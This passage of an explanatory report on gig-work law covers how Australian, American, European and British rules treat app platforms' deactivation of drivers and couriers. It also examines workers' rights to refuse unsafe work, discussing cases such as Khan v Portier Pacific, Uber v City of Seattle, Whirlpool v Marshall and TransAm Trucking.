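- Uber's warnings told Ayyub he could get support from "a person" but didn't mention a union delegate or employee, as the Code requires
- Uber decided to remove him on 3 June 2025 but took more than five weeks to tell him, although its software had acted quickly at every earlier stage

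It ordered Uber to reactivate him and to discuss with him how much lost pay it owed. Under the ruling, a platform could still set a minimum rating if it told couriers the standard and the method in advance, counted only ratings given after that, and let a person weigh each courier's explanation.

The Full Bench overturned a January 2026 decision against Ayyub and departed from two earlier decisions that had accepted the 85 per cent threshold. The couriers in those two cases had represented themselves, whereas Ayyub had the Transport Workers' Union and a barrister, who raised points new to the Commission. According to HR Legal, Hasnain Ali lost one of the earlier cases because Uber had sent him every notice in the right order.

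### Wins and losses since then

The Commission's file numbers give a rough idea of how many people have used the scheme. Rehman's claim, filed on 30 December 2025, was number 384 for that year. The number of workers is probably lower, because some people file twice, as Hotak did. Published decisions don't show the success rate, because the Commission first tries to settle claims by conciliation, and settled claims need no ruling.

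Workers have also won against companies other than Uber. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission ordered reactivation and payment of lost earnings. In 2026 the Commission ordered the ride-hailing company DiDi to reactivate a 66-year-old driver whom a passenger had accused of racist behaviour, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026). DiDi had suspended him, extended the suspension and then removed him permanently, without following the Code.

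Most of the reported wins since Ayyub's involve passenger complaints. *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) describes a ruling in May that Uber had given a driver too little information and hadn't properly investigated. Fair Work Mate records that another driver, with twelve complaints against him, won because Uber had not followed the Code.

*Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes what may be the hardest of these decisions to accept. Passengers made 16 complaints about one driver between December 2022 and May 2025. The allegations included using his phone while driving, driving at up to 130 km/h, making sexual comments and touching someone without consent. Uber messaged him about each complaint, and he usually denied the accusation or didn't answer. Uber often took it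 no further. After one complaint, it told him there were "two sides to every story", and after another, that his account had no restrictions. It later cited some of these complaints as reasons to remove him.

Commissioner Oanh Tran ruled that this was unfair. She also found that Uber's warnings lacked required content, that its notices were too vague and that it hadn't made reasonable inquiries. Uber argued that the number and consistency of the complaints proved misconduct, but she disagreed. The outcome may well worry passengers, but Uber had more than two years to investigate. If even a few of the complaints were true, its habit of closing them after a denial had already put passengers at risk.

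Drivers have lost when Uber followed the Code and had evidence of a valid reason. Fair Work Mate describes three such cases. In one, the Commission upheld the removal of a driver with more than 16,000 trips after reports of substance abuse. Another driver lost after three complaints about his driving, and a third after two riders said he had asked them to pay outside the app.

Four riders accused a driver named Anwar of rude and aggressive behaviour, including suggestive remarks to two young women. Deputy President Dean found that Uber had warned him, sent a preliminary notice and considered his responses, according to Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026). A Full Bench refused him permission to appeal, and he took the case to the Federal Court.

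On 30 November 2026, Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026) reported that the court had dismissed Anwar's challenge without a full trial and ordered him to pay costs. He had argued that the Commission's hearing file omitted documents that Uber had been forced to produce, but the court explained that such documents don't automatically become evidence. Anwar had prepared his submissions with a large language model, which the court blamed for his misconceptions. The court was checking the Full Bench's decision for serious legal errors, so its judgment gives little guidance on how the Code applies to other drivers.

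A 2026 reform may make claims quicker but riskier for people without a lawyer. For most applications made since 7 July, the Commission can decide a case on written documents if both sides agree. It can also dismiss a claim that has no reasonable prospects of success and require the worker to get permission before trying again.

### Complaints the driver can't identify

Zeeshan Aslam Khan began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2022. In August 2024 a customer reported that he had offered $100 for a kiss, refused to leave and then kept calling. Uber told Khan only that it had received feedback about "inappropriate behaviour" and blocked him for two days. When it restored his account, it mentioned unwanted sexual comments.

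On 16 July 2025 a second customer wrote that, at 1 a.m. on a dark road, the courier had asked whether she was alone and asked for her Snapchat. The Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) records that Uber blocked him again and, before speaking to him, told the customer that it would not tolerate this behaviour and refunded her.

When an Uber employee phoned Khan on 19 July, Khan asked which delivery the complaint was about. The employee would give him only the date, and refused to say whether the customer was female when Khan asked. Khan then described a customer who hadn't seemed sober. In a second call two days later, he referred to this customer as "he", but the person who had complained was a woman, so Khan may have been defending himself over the wrong delivery.

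Uber restored Khan's account just after midnight on 20 July, with a warning. Less than 14 hours later it sent him a preliminary notice based on the same two complaints and suspended him again. It ended his access on 29 July. Commissioner Sloan found in January 2026 that Uber had not complied with the Code, and ordered it to reactivate Khan's account and pay him for the work he had lost.

Two provisions of the Code make cases like this difficult. Section 17 lets a platform withhold information about someone if it reasonably considers that disclosure may put that person at risk. Section 13(9) lets a platform treat a complaint as established if the worker doesn't answer it adequately. A courier who is told less about a complaint is less able to answer it adequately, and is therefore easier to remove.

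Both provisions have a sensible purpose. Couriers know where customers live, and a customer who reports harassment may reasonably fear that the courier will come back. She also may not want to relive the incident in a hearing. Khan's first accuser didn't answer Uber's calls and was relieved that she could write instead. Platforms can't force customers to give evidence, and if they required it, fewer people would report sexual harassment.

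But drivers can also be victims of false complaints. A driver named Warraich told Uber that a rider had demanded two stops that weren't on the booking. By his account in a Fair Work Commission decision (2025), he asked her to add them in the app, but she refused and threatened him with a bad rating and a fake report. He won his case. If his account is right, the rider used the complaints system to punish him for declining an instruction, and he could explain this only because he knew which trip the complaint was about.

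In many cases a platform could describe the accusation without identifying the customer. Uber could have told Khan that a customer said he had asked whether she was alone and requested her Snapchat. That would have been much easier to answer than an accusation of asking "personal questions", and it wouldn't have revealed her name or address, though he might still have guessed who she was. A platform with a specific reason to fear retaliation should be able to say less, but it should then investigate more itself instead of relying on the courier's poor answer.

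### Uber's safety objection

In September 2026 Uber said that the deactivation laws were endangering passengers. Its statement arose from the case of a driver who had received three complaints in four months. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that one passenger accused him of driving nearly 50 km/h over the limit, swerving and hitting potholes while texting and using YouTube. The other two said that he had been speeding while on Instagram and on phone calls. He denied all the allegations, pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips and suggested that the passengers had been drunk.

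Uber's records put the driver at 93 km/h in a 60 zone on the first trip, 89 in a 40 zone on the second and 92 in an 80 zone on the third. Commissioner Stephen Crawford did not accept these figures because Uber had not produced adequate raw data to support them. The passengers had not given evidence, and the driver's account had held up in cross-examination. Crawford thought it conceivable that all three riders had complained because they disliked the driver. He also found that Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to answer them properly, and ordered Uber to reactivate his account.

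Uber appealed and asked the Commission to suspend the order. It objected that Crawford had decided the case from documents, without hearing the witnesses himself, although so much depended on the driver's credibility. It also said that he had ignored the risks of revealing who had complained and played down the danger to passengers. Uber raised its concerns with Safe Transport Victoria, and Uber's head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, called on the federal government to change the law so that platforms can act on "legitimate safety reports and patterns of concerning behaviour".

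The Transport Workers' Union had represented the driver, and its national secretary, Michael Kaine, replied that Uber needed "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". He said the company couldn't even agree with itself about its own data.

Uber has a point that three strangers who separately report the same dangerous habit are more convincing than one, since it seems less likely that all three invented it out of dislike. A rule that in practice requires passengers to testify would leave many dangerous drivers on the road. But Uber can check a speeding accusation without their testimony. It could have given the driver and the Commission the location data for each trip, with the passengers' names removed. If the data showed him driving at 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone, his clean record would hardly have mattered.

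Sexual harassment complaints are harder to assess because there is usually no such record. Passengers are also pressing Uber to do more about harassment. *Uber hits a speed bump over alleged mistreatment of female passengers* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the law firm Slater and Gordon was investigating a possible class action over how Uber handled women's reports of sexual assault and harassment by drivers. Better investigations would help with both drivers' and passengers' complaints, while removing drivers more quickly on the same evidence would help only with the passengers'.

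The government had already changed the Code once by then, through the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The amended version has applied since 12 June, so Uber was still dissatisfied with the Code when it called for changes in September.

The Commission has found a way to protect passengers without leaving the driver to bear the full loss of income during a delay. In another 2026 case, a Deputy President ordered Uber to reinstate a driver accused of touching a female passenger, which he denied. Uber appealed, and the Commission put the order on hold because Uber had an arguable case about how to interpret the Code. Fair Work Mate's *Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd v the Applicant* reports that the Commission made the hold conditional on Uber paying the driver until the appeal hearing. That driver had already won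 once, however, and the Code doesn't require a platform to pay a driver it suspends during its own investigation.

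## Deactivation laws in Seattle, New York and other parts of the United States

American couriers and drivers have no national tribunal like Australia's Fair Work Commission. Even employees in the United States mostly work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason except an illegal one, such as race or union activity. Platforms treat most app workers as independent contractors, and the main federal laws on collective bargaining, workplace safety and job discrimination protect only employees. Congress has not passed a law on deactivation, which leaves the problem to cities and states.

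The companies run their own appeals, but few drivers seem to get their accounts back. In Chicago, platforms reinstated fewer than 4 per cent of the more than 30,000 ride-hailing drivers they had removed, according to city data reported in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). The figure doesn't show how many drivers appealed or how many removals were mistakes.

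### Seattle's list of unacceptable reasons

Seattle passed its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance in August 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. It protects delivery couriers and some other app workers, but not ride-hailing drivers, who are covered by a separate state law. The ordinance applies to temporary account blocks as well as permanent ones.

A company must give workers a written policy that is specific enough for them to understand what counts as a violation and how to avoid one. The Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a federal appeal ruling on the ordinance, reprints its main section. The policy must be "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations", and eight kinds of policy automatically fail this test. A company may not deactivate a worker for:

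- her availability or the hours she works
- rejecting an offer, a type of offer, or any number or proportion of offers
- cancelling an accepted offer with cause
- contacting the company
- her overall customer ratings alone
- what she says about pay or working conditions, including to customers and the press
- asserting her legal rights
- a background check or driving record, except for egregious misconduct or where another law requires it

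The rule on rejected offers protects a courier who turns down a delivery in a storm. She doesn't have to show that the road was dangerous, because she may reject any offer for any reason. Once she accepts an order, she needs cause to cancel it. Under Seattle's minimum-pay law for app workers, to which the ordinance refers, an unforeseen obstacle that makes it impracticable to finish on time is a valid cause, and a flooded street would probably count. That law also forbids penalties milder than deactivation for declining offers, such as offering her less desirable work.

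The rule on ratings would have stopped Uber from removing Umair Ayyub, the Canberra courier, just because his rating fell below 85 per cent. However, the Ninth Circuit notes that companies may still act on ratings if they consider more than the score, such as customers' comments.

### Notice, records and someone who can reinstate

Before most deactivations, a company must carry out a fair investigation and show that the violation more likely than not happened. It must apply its rules consistently and consider the worker's history, so a courier with 5,000 good deliveries shouldn't lose her account over one late order. It must also give the worker 14 days' notice and the records it relied on.

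The worker then has 90 days to challenge the decision within the company. The company must answer within 14 days, and a person with authority to reinstate her must certify the answer. The EU directive is weaker on this point, since its contact person only needs authority to discuss the decision. However, Seattle's rules on what a company must do before deactivation don't expressly require a person to make the original decision.

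A company can remove a worker immediately if the law requires it or if she has committed "egregious misconduct". Such misconduct includes endangering, threatening, harassing or abusing someone, and deliberately causing economic harm. Minor traffic violations and collisions don't count unless she has had more than three violations or at-fault collisions in three years. The company normally has 14 days to complete its investigation after an immediate removal.

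Seattle is phasing in city enforcement of its deactivation law. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, until 31 May 2027 the office can investigate only whether a company followed the required procedure, such as giving notice and access to records. From 1 June 2027 it can also investigate whether the company had a permissible reason. Until then, a courier who loses her account for rejecting offers has to enforce the requirement for a permissible reason herself. She must first use the company's own procedure, and can sue once the company gives its initial response or 14 days after she submits her challenge.

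### The free speech challenge

Uber sued shortly before the ordinance took effect, and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, joined the case. On 31 December 2024, Judge Marsha Pechman refused to block the ordinance. Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Fail to Block Seattle Courier Deactivation Rules* (2025) reports that she saw no likelihood of success on any of Uber's claims.

On appeal, the companies argued that requiring them to have a written, reasonable policy forced them to speak in violation of the First Amendment. They also argued that the standard was too vague to follow. They did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations.

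On 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the vagueness argument unanimously and the speech argument by two votes to one. Judge Richard Clifton's majority opinion treats the ordinance as a law about closing accounts. Companies have to write something down to comply, as many laws about conduct require. A ban on race discrimination, for example, forces an employer to take down a sign saying "White Applicants Only", but courts still treat the ban as a rule about hiring. Uber and Instacart also remain free to tell workers that they disagree with the city.

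The majority added that the companies would lose even if their policies were speech, because the policies would be commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less. A government can make a business disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome. A single web page would be enough to give the notice Seattle requires.

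Judge Mark Bennett dissented on the speech claim. He argued that a company writing a deactivation policy has to weigh safety against efficiency, so the policy is an opinion and not just a fact. He also pointed out that the city could already fine companies over their written policies but not yet over unwarranted deactivations, which made it hard to treat the writing as incidental. The majority replied that workers could sue over either from the start. Bennett's argument about opinions would also apply to many other workplace policies, such as those on safety and harassment, because employers exercise judgment when they write them. He did not conclude that the ordinance was unconstitutional, and would have sent the case back for the district court to reconsider.

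The case isn't over. According to *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026), Uber and Instacart asked the Ninth Circuit to revisit its ruling, and Seattle opposed the request in June. The court mentions a stay agreed between the parties without explaining what it suspends, but the city's labour office treats the ordinance as in force.

### New York's two laws

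New York City has passed one deactivation law for ride-hailing drivers and another for delivery workers. Neither is in force.

Local Law 52 of 2026 would let Uber and Lyft remove a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason or because another law required it, according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024). Just cause means roughly that the driver failed to do the job satisfactorily or committed misconduct that demonstrably and materially harmed the company's legitimate interests. The city already applied this standard to fast-food workers.

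The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) explains how the law would work. Companies could still set their own standards of conduct, but would have to use progressive discipline, trying milder measures before removing a driver. Drivers would normally get 14 days' notice identifying the rule they had allegedly broken. Removed drivers would get a packet of information, including the text and date of any relevant customer complaints. Drivers removed since July 2019 could ask for reconsideration, but not for back pay.

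The remedies depend on what the company did wrong. If it had no valid reason, the driver could get his account back and recover lost earnings, including tips. If it had a valid reason but sent a defective notice that it later corrected, the department could seek only $500 for the driver and an order to comply. In Australia, by contrast, defective notices have helped several drivers win reinstatement.

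The proposed rules also leave a gap for short suspensions. Blocking a driver doesn't count as deactivation until it has lasted 72 hours in a row or 168 hours in total within a year. A company could therefore block a driver twice for 71 hours and once for 25, almost a week in total, without having to send him a notice of deactivation.

Uber and Lyft sued in June 2026 over New York City's deactivation law, which was due to take effect on 28 July. In July a federal judge blocked the city from enforcing it while the case continues. Judge Woods relied on the part of the US Constitution that limits laws impairing existing contracts. Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft In Dispute Over New York Deactivation* (2026) reports his finding that the law probably "substantially impairs" the companies' contracts with their drivers. A broad public purpose can justify such an impairment, but he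 thought this law protected only "a narrow class of drivers", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law* (2026).

Shekar Krishnan, the council member who sponsored the law, had said that class included almost 100,000 people, in a statement reproduced in Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards*. By the judge's reasoning, a law that covered more kinds of worker might be easier to defend, even though it would interfere with more contracts. The city could also try limiting the law to new contracts, since the constitutional rule protects only existing ones, but that would leave out most of the drivers the city wants to help.

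The New York and Seattle rulings don't contradict each other, because the Ninth Circuit considered speech and vagueness, not the impairment of contracts. Both courts were deciding only whether to block a law temporarily. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions and workers' advocates have asked the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, to let the New York law take effect.

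The delivery law, Local Law 34, is due to take effect in January 2027. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October 2026 to stop it. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, reports that the law requires companies to give reasons, use progressive discipline, provide an independent appeals process and give 120 days' notice of permanent removal. That notice period is surprisingly long, since ride-hailing drivers get 14 days and Amazon calls the two laws nearly identical. It may apply only to some removals.

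### Safety, fraud and cost

The companies mainly object that these laws would keep dangerous people on their apps. BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that Uber and Lyft said they would have to keep bad drivers who threaten the public. But the New York ride-hailing law lets companies immediately remove drivers for violence, sexual harassment, account sharing or fraud. The proposed rules extend this to anyone the company reasonably considers an unreasonable risk to public safety, and define "imminent danger" to include financial and emotional harm.

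The companies must still justify the removal later. That could be difficult if one passenger reports harassment that nobody recorded, as the Australian cases show. This is a fair concern, but it is about how much evidence an arbitrator or court should demand, and addressing it doesn't require giving the companies complete freedom to remove drivers.

The companies also object to giving reasons. In its suit against the delivery law, which Lebowitz quotes, Uber repeats the argument about fraud detection that it made in Amsterdam. Instacart argues that even limited detail can reveal which customer complained. For ride-hailing drivers, the city has proposed letting a company redact information that could endanger a passenger or expose its fraud-detection methods. The company would have to mark or log what it removed. If the redaction was in a notice, it would also have to show the hidden text,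 on request, to the department during an investigation or to an arbitrator or court. As with trade secrets under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, someone outside the company could then check whether the secrecy was necessary.

The laws' costs to companies and effects on orders are harder to judge. Instacart says it deactivated about 5 per cent of its New York workers in the past year, or around 600 people. Amazon deactivated about 2.9 per cent, or roughly 2,100. Investigating about 2,700 cases a year would cost the two companies money, but these figures don't show how many cases they already investigate properly. According to Legal Newsline, Uber says the Seattle law has let problematic couriers stay on its platform longer and harmed thousands of orders. That doesn't show a large effect without the total number of orders or the number of bad orders before the law.

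Delivery workers also make a safety argument. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a New York couriers' group, says companies use the threat of deactivation to make them ride faster and complete more orders. If that is right, making it easy for companies to remove couriers protects some customers but puts couriers and other people on the road at greater risk.

### Washington State, Colorado and California

Under Washington's 2022 law for ride-hailing drivers, a small charge on each trip pays for a drivers' organisation to help them. When Uber or Lyft deactivates a driver, the organisation can obtain an explanation with the supporting information, and can represent the driver, who therefore doesn't have to find a lawyer. The two sides first try to settle the dispute informally. If they fail, a panel that includes a neutral person chosen by both sides decides whether the company had just cause. The panel's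 decision is binding and can include back pay.

Colorado passed two laws in 2024, one for ride-hailing and one for delivery, that focus on transparency. Companies must explain their deactivation policies, give reasons for deactivations and let workers ask for reconsideration. They must also tell workers more about a job and its pay before the worker accepts it. Neither law sets a general just-cause standard or creates a neutral panel like Washington's, so the company still decides the appeal.

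In California, voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020, which lets app companies treat drivers and couriers as contractors if the companies meet certain conditions. The contract must list the grounds for termination, and the company may end the contract only on those grounds and must offer an appeal. Because the company writes the list and runs the appeal, the rules mainly protect workers from removal for undisclosed reasons.

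Under Proposition 22, a company can treat workers as contractors only if it doesn't require them to accept any particular request as a condition of keeping access to the app. This protects workers' access when they decline jobs, but it doesn't clearly forbid the company from giving them fewer or worse offers.

A 2025 California law, Assembly Bill 1340, lets ride-hailing drivers form unions and bargain with the companies, including over deactivation. It doesn't cover delivery couriers. It also doesn't give drivers an immediate way to recover an account, since they must first choose a union, which must then win an agreement on deactivation.

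### Arbitration clauses

Many app workers' contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private adjudicator decides them instead of a court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, states and cities generally can't cancel these clauses. The New York department accepts that its ride-hailing law doesn't override them, and expects nearly all private claims by drivers to go to the arbitration forums that Uber and Lyft chose.

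An arbitrator can still order a company to obey a deactivation law. But arbitration is usually private, so one driver's win doesn't help other drivers the way Ayyub's public ruling can help couriers in Australia. The US Supreme Court has also allowed companies to require workers to bring claims individually, even when the same software deactivated hundreds of people for the same reason.

The Federal Arbitration Act exempts transport workers in interstate commerce. The Ninth Circuit applied that exemption to Amazon's delivery drivers in 2020, but federal courts have generally not applied it to ride-hailing drivers, because their trips are mostly local.

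Public enforcement avoids the problem because an arbitration agreement doesn't bind an agency that hasn't signed it. If New York's law takes effect, a driver could complain to the department, which could bring a case before the city's administrative tribunal. Seattle's labour office will also be able to use its wider powers from June 2027 regardless of a worker's arbitration agreement. Until then, a courier with a valid arbitration clause who loses her account for declining orders will usually have to dispute the reason with the company and then before an arbitrator.

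## Refusing unsafe work when the order comes from an app

Seattle lets couriers turn down any offer for any reason, but few other places do. Elsewhere, a worker who stops because the job has become dangerous usually has to rely on safety laws written for factories and building sites, where a foreman gives the orders.

### Two men and a wire screen

At Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet up caught anything that fell from the conveyors carrying parts overhead. Maintenance workers climbed onto the screen to clear it. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court recounts that several had fallen partly through the mesh before one fell to his death on 28 June 1974. The company then banned workers from stepping on the screen or its frame.

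Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell still thought the screen was unsafe. On 9 July they asked the plant's safety director how to contact the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He told them, but added that they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing". The next night their foreman ordered them to work on a section of the old mesh, apparently in breach of the company's own ban. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

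The Secretary of Labor sued on the workers' behalf. American safety law did not expressly let workers refuse a task, but a regulation the Secretary had issued, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), did. Whirlpool argued that Congress had already rejected the idea when it voted down a "strike with pay" clause. The Court unanimously upheld the regulation. It reasoned that the clause had dealt with toxic substances, allowed employers 60 days to fix the problem and guaranteed full pay, so its rejection was weak evidence of what Congress thought about emergencies.

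Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to OSHA's investigators, divides the regulation into five conditions. An employee has to meet all of them:

1. She reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. She refuses in good faith.
3. She has no reasonable alternative.
4. There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual legal channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
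5. Where possible, she has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

Unless all five conditions are met, the default rule applies, and an employer doesn't ordinarily break the law by disciplining an employee who refuses normal work over an alleged hazard (OSHA, 2019). The worker therefore has to judge on the spot whether the conditions are met, and she risks her job if a court later disagrees.

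OSHA staff have struggled to apply the test. Garrahan describes a labourer whose employer fired him about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift he said he had never learned to use. Investigators dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called OSHA, without asking whether he'd had time to. The agency closed 165 complaints as unprotected refusals in the 2014 financial year. Its guidance is also inconsistent. Garrahan's checklist for investigators doesn't require the risk to be "imminent", but OSHA's public page, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, requires workers to genuinely believe that it is.

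The Supreme Court had no doubt that the reprimands were unlawful discrimination if the refusal was protected, but it left open whether Whirlpool also owed the men their six hours' pay. The pay question matters a great deal to a courier who earns money only when she delivers.

### Alphonse Maddin's trailer

Truck drivers in the United States have a separate statute, the Surface Transportation Assistance Act. The Tenth Circuit's *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016) shows that a worker's legal protection can depend heavily on how they refuse.

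Alphonse Maddin was low on fuel when he stopped beside an Illinois motorway at about 11 p.m. one night in January 2009. Ten minutes later, his trailer's brakes had frozen. He reported this and waited for a repair truck, but his cab heater wasn't working either. When his cousin phoned at 1.18 a.m., Maddin's speech was slurred and he couldn't feel his feet. He called the company again, and the dispatcher told him to "hang in there".

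Half an hour later Maddin unhitched the trailer and called his supervisor, who told him either to drag the trailer with its brakes locked or to stay with it. Maddin drove off in the truck to find help. The repair truck arrived less than 15 minutes later, and he came back to meet it. TransAm fired him within a week for abandoning his load.

The statute protects a driver who "refuses to operate a vehicle" because he reasonably fears that its condition will cause serious injury, provided he has asked the employer to fix it. Two of the three judges ruled for Maddin, although TransAm argued that he had operated his vehicle by driving it away. They accepted the Labor Department's view that "operate" covers more than driving, so a driver can refuse to operate his rig as his employer directs and still drive part of it. Maddin got his job back, with back pay.

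Judge Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. He argued that Maddin had been free to sit and wait, which the statute protects, but that TransAm had fired him for driving in a way it had forbidden, which no law gave him a right to do. Gorsuch thought it might be fair to ask whether the company had been wise or kind, but that judges should not decide this. He suggested that Congress may have found it easier to agree on a right to refuse to drive than on rules for when drivers may overrule their employers.

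His reading fits the statute's wording more naturally, but it protects a man with numb feet in an unheated cab only for as long as he stays there. The majority relied partly on a doctrine of deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a court might rule differently today. However, the two judges said they would have reached the same result using a dictionary.

A courier who pulls over and waits has refused under either reading. But if she turns back with the food, or takes a longer, lit road instead of the app's route, her conduct is closer to Maddin's.

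### What other laws require

Convention 155, adopted in 1981 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, sets an international standard. Article 13 protects a worker from "undue consequences" for leaving a situation that he has reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to his life or health. Under Article 19(f), he must report the situation at once to his immediate supervisor, and the employer can't require anyone to return while the danger continues. The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work, No. 193, addresses the subject in Article 5.

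Under Article 8 of EU Directive 89/391, the basis of European safety law since 1989, workers who leave a dangerous area because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" may not suffer any disadvantage for it. If they can't contact their immediate superior, they must also be able to take appropriate steps themselves, using their knowledge and the technical means they have, and they keep their protection unless they act carelessly or negligently. This second rule would have suited Maddin better than the American statute because it protects sensible action as well as refusal.

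Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects people who leave unsafe work or take protective steps. Section 44 bars employers from subjecting them to any "detriment" for doing so, and section 100 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss them for it. Until 2021 both sections covered only employees. A union of mostly low-paid migrant and gig-economy workers challenged this limit during the pandemic and won in part in the High Court, in *IWUGB v SSWP and Others* (2020).

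The dispute concerned "workers", a British category between employees and the fully self-employed. The government argued that workers didn't need section 44, because someone who walks away from danger will nearly always say why, and whistleblowing law protects people who speak up. Mr Justice Chamberlain disagreed, because a worker might leave without telling anyone, and whistleblowing law covers penalties imposed because of what people have said, "not because of what they have done". He declared that Britain had failed to implement the directive. He didn't require Britain to extend section 100 as well, since British law gives these workers no protection from unfair dismissal.

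The ruling itself didn't protect any workers, but Parliament closed the gap with the *Employment Rights Act 1996 (Protection from Detriment in Health and Safety Cases)* (2021), which moved the relevant part of section 44 into a new subsection covering all workers from 31 May 2021. If a company ends the contract of a worker who isn't an employee, a tribunal can award compensation up to the amount an employee would get. It can't order the company to take the worker back, so a driver who loses her account this way can't get it restored through the tribunal.

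| Law | Danger required | Belief required | Who is covered | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safety regulation | Death or serious injury, too urgent for an inspection | Genuine, and reasonable in the circumstances | Employees | The worker's side must show all five conditions and that the employer penalised the refusal |
| US trucking statute | Serious injury because of the vehicle's condition | Reasonable | Drivers of heavy commercial vehicles, including contractors | The driver must show that refusing contributed to the penalty. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
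| ILO Convention 155 | Imminent and serious, to life or health | Reasonable justification | Employed persons | Left to national law |
| EU Directive 89/391, Article 8 | Serious and imminent, and also unavoidable if the worker simply leaves | Not specified for leaving. For other steps, judged by the worker's knowledge and means | Workers under the EU definition, except domestic servants | Left mostly to national law |
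| UK sections 44 and 100 | Serious and imminent. If she leaves, also one she couldn't reasonably avert | Reasonable | Workers for detriment, employees for dismissal | The worker must show the danger, her belief and the detriment. The employer must show why it acted |

### One courier, eight offers

Suppose a bicycle courier is carrying an order at 8 p.m. when a storm brings branches down onto the road. She shelters in a doorway for 40 minutes, messages the platform through the app and gets an automatic reply. She lets eight more delivery offers expire while she waits. The platform calculates her acceptance rate from her last 100 offers. The rate was 92 per cent that afternoon, and it falls to 84 per cent if she had accepted the eight oldest offers, which the missed ones replace. The missed offers count towards her rate until she has received another 100, which takes 20 hours at five an hour.

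If she is an employee in the United States, she probably meets most of the five conditions, because falling branches can kill, she has no time to arrange an inspection, and she has tried to tell the company. OSHA would still ask whether she could easily have done the job more safely, perhaps by pushing the bicycle along a sheltered street.

It is harder to say whether a lower acceptance rate is a penalty. A lower score that loses a courier shifts looks much like the reprimands in *Whirlpool*. The Court there defined discrimination as treating an employee less favourably than others in a similar position, and the platform can say that its formula treats every missed offer alike, whether the courier was in a storm or at home. But Whirlpool might equally have reprimanded anyone who disobeyed a foreman, and the Court still called the reprimands discrimination.

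The trucking statute doesn't help her, because it covers only heavy commercial vehicles. It could protect a lorry driver who refused to drive in the same storm, even if the lorry had no defect. Federal rules tell drivers to stop when conditions become dangerous enough, and the statute protects anyone who refuses to break those rules.

Under Convention 155, the worker has left an imminent and serious danger and tried to report it. The platform can't require her to return while the storm lasts, though it may argue that an offer isn't a requirement. That argument is weak if she loses work by declining offers. The EU directive's ban on "any disadvantage" is the broadest wording and seems to cover a lower rank, but she would have to rely on the national law that implements it.

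The British test fits her situation best. It protects a worker who leaves and also one who refuses to return while the danger persists, which fairly describes someone ignoring eight offers from a doorway. "Detriment" can include getting fewer offers. Her difficulty lies in the reason for the detriment. The platform must show why it acted, and it will say that its software counted missed offers and had no data on the weather.

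TransAm similarly argued that it had fired Maddin for abandoning a trailer, not for refusing an order. The Labor Department's review board found the two "inextricably intertwined", and the Tenth Circuit agreed. A British tribunal doesn't have to follow an American court, but the same reasoning applies well to app work. If a worker refuses unsafe work by missing offers, a penalty for the missed offers punishes the refusal.

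A courier also has to know that she has been penalized. Deemer and Cornwell received written reprimands, but a courier whose rank has quietly fallen may not find out until the deadline for a claim has passed. In the United States she has 30 days to complain to OSHA, and if the agency declines to sue, she can't sue under this rule herself. Platforms could avoid most of this by not counting offers that expire during a severe weather warning. Deliveroo corrected its Italian riders' statistics when its own site crashed, so such adjustments are feasible.

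### No supervisor to call

Several of these laws are written as if every worker has a supervisor. Maddin's supervisor told him to do something dangerous, but Maddin could at least describe his symptoms and get an answer from a person, while the courier in the doorway got an automatic reply.

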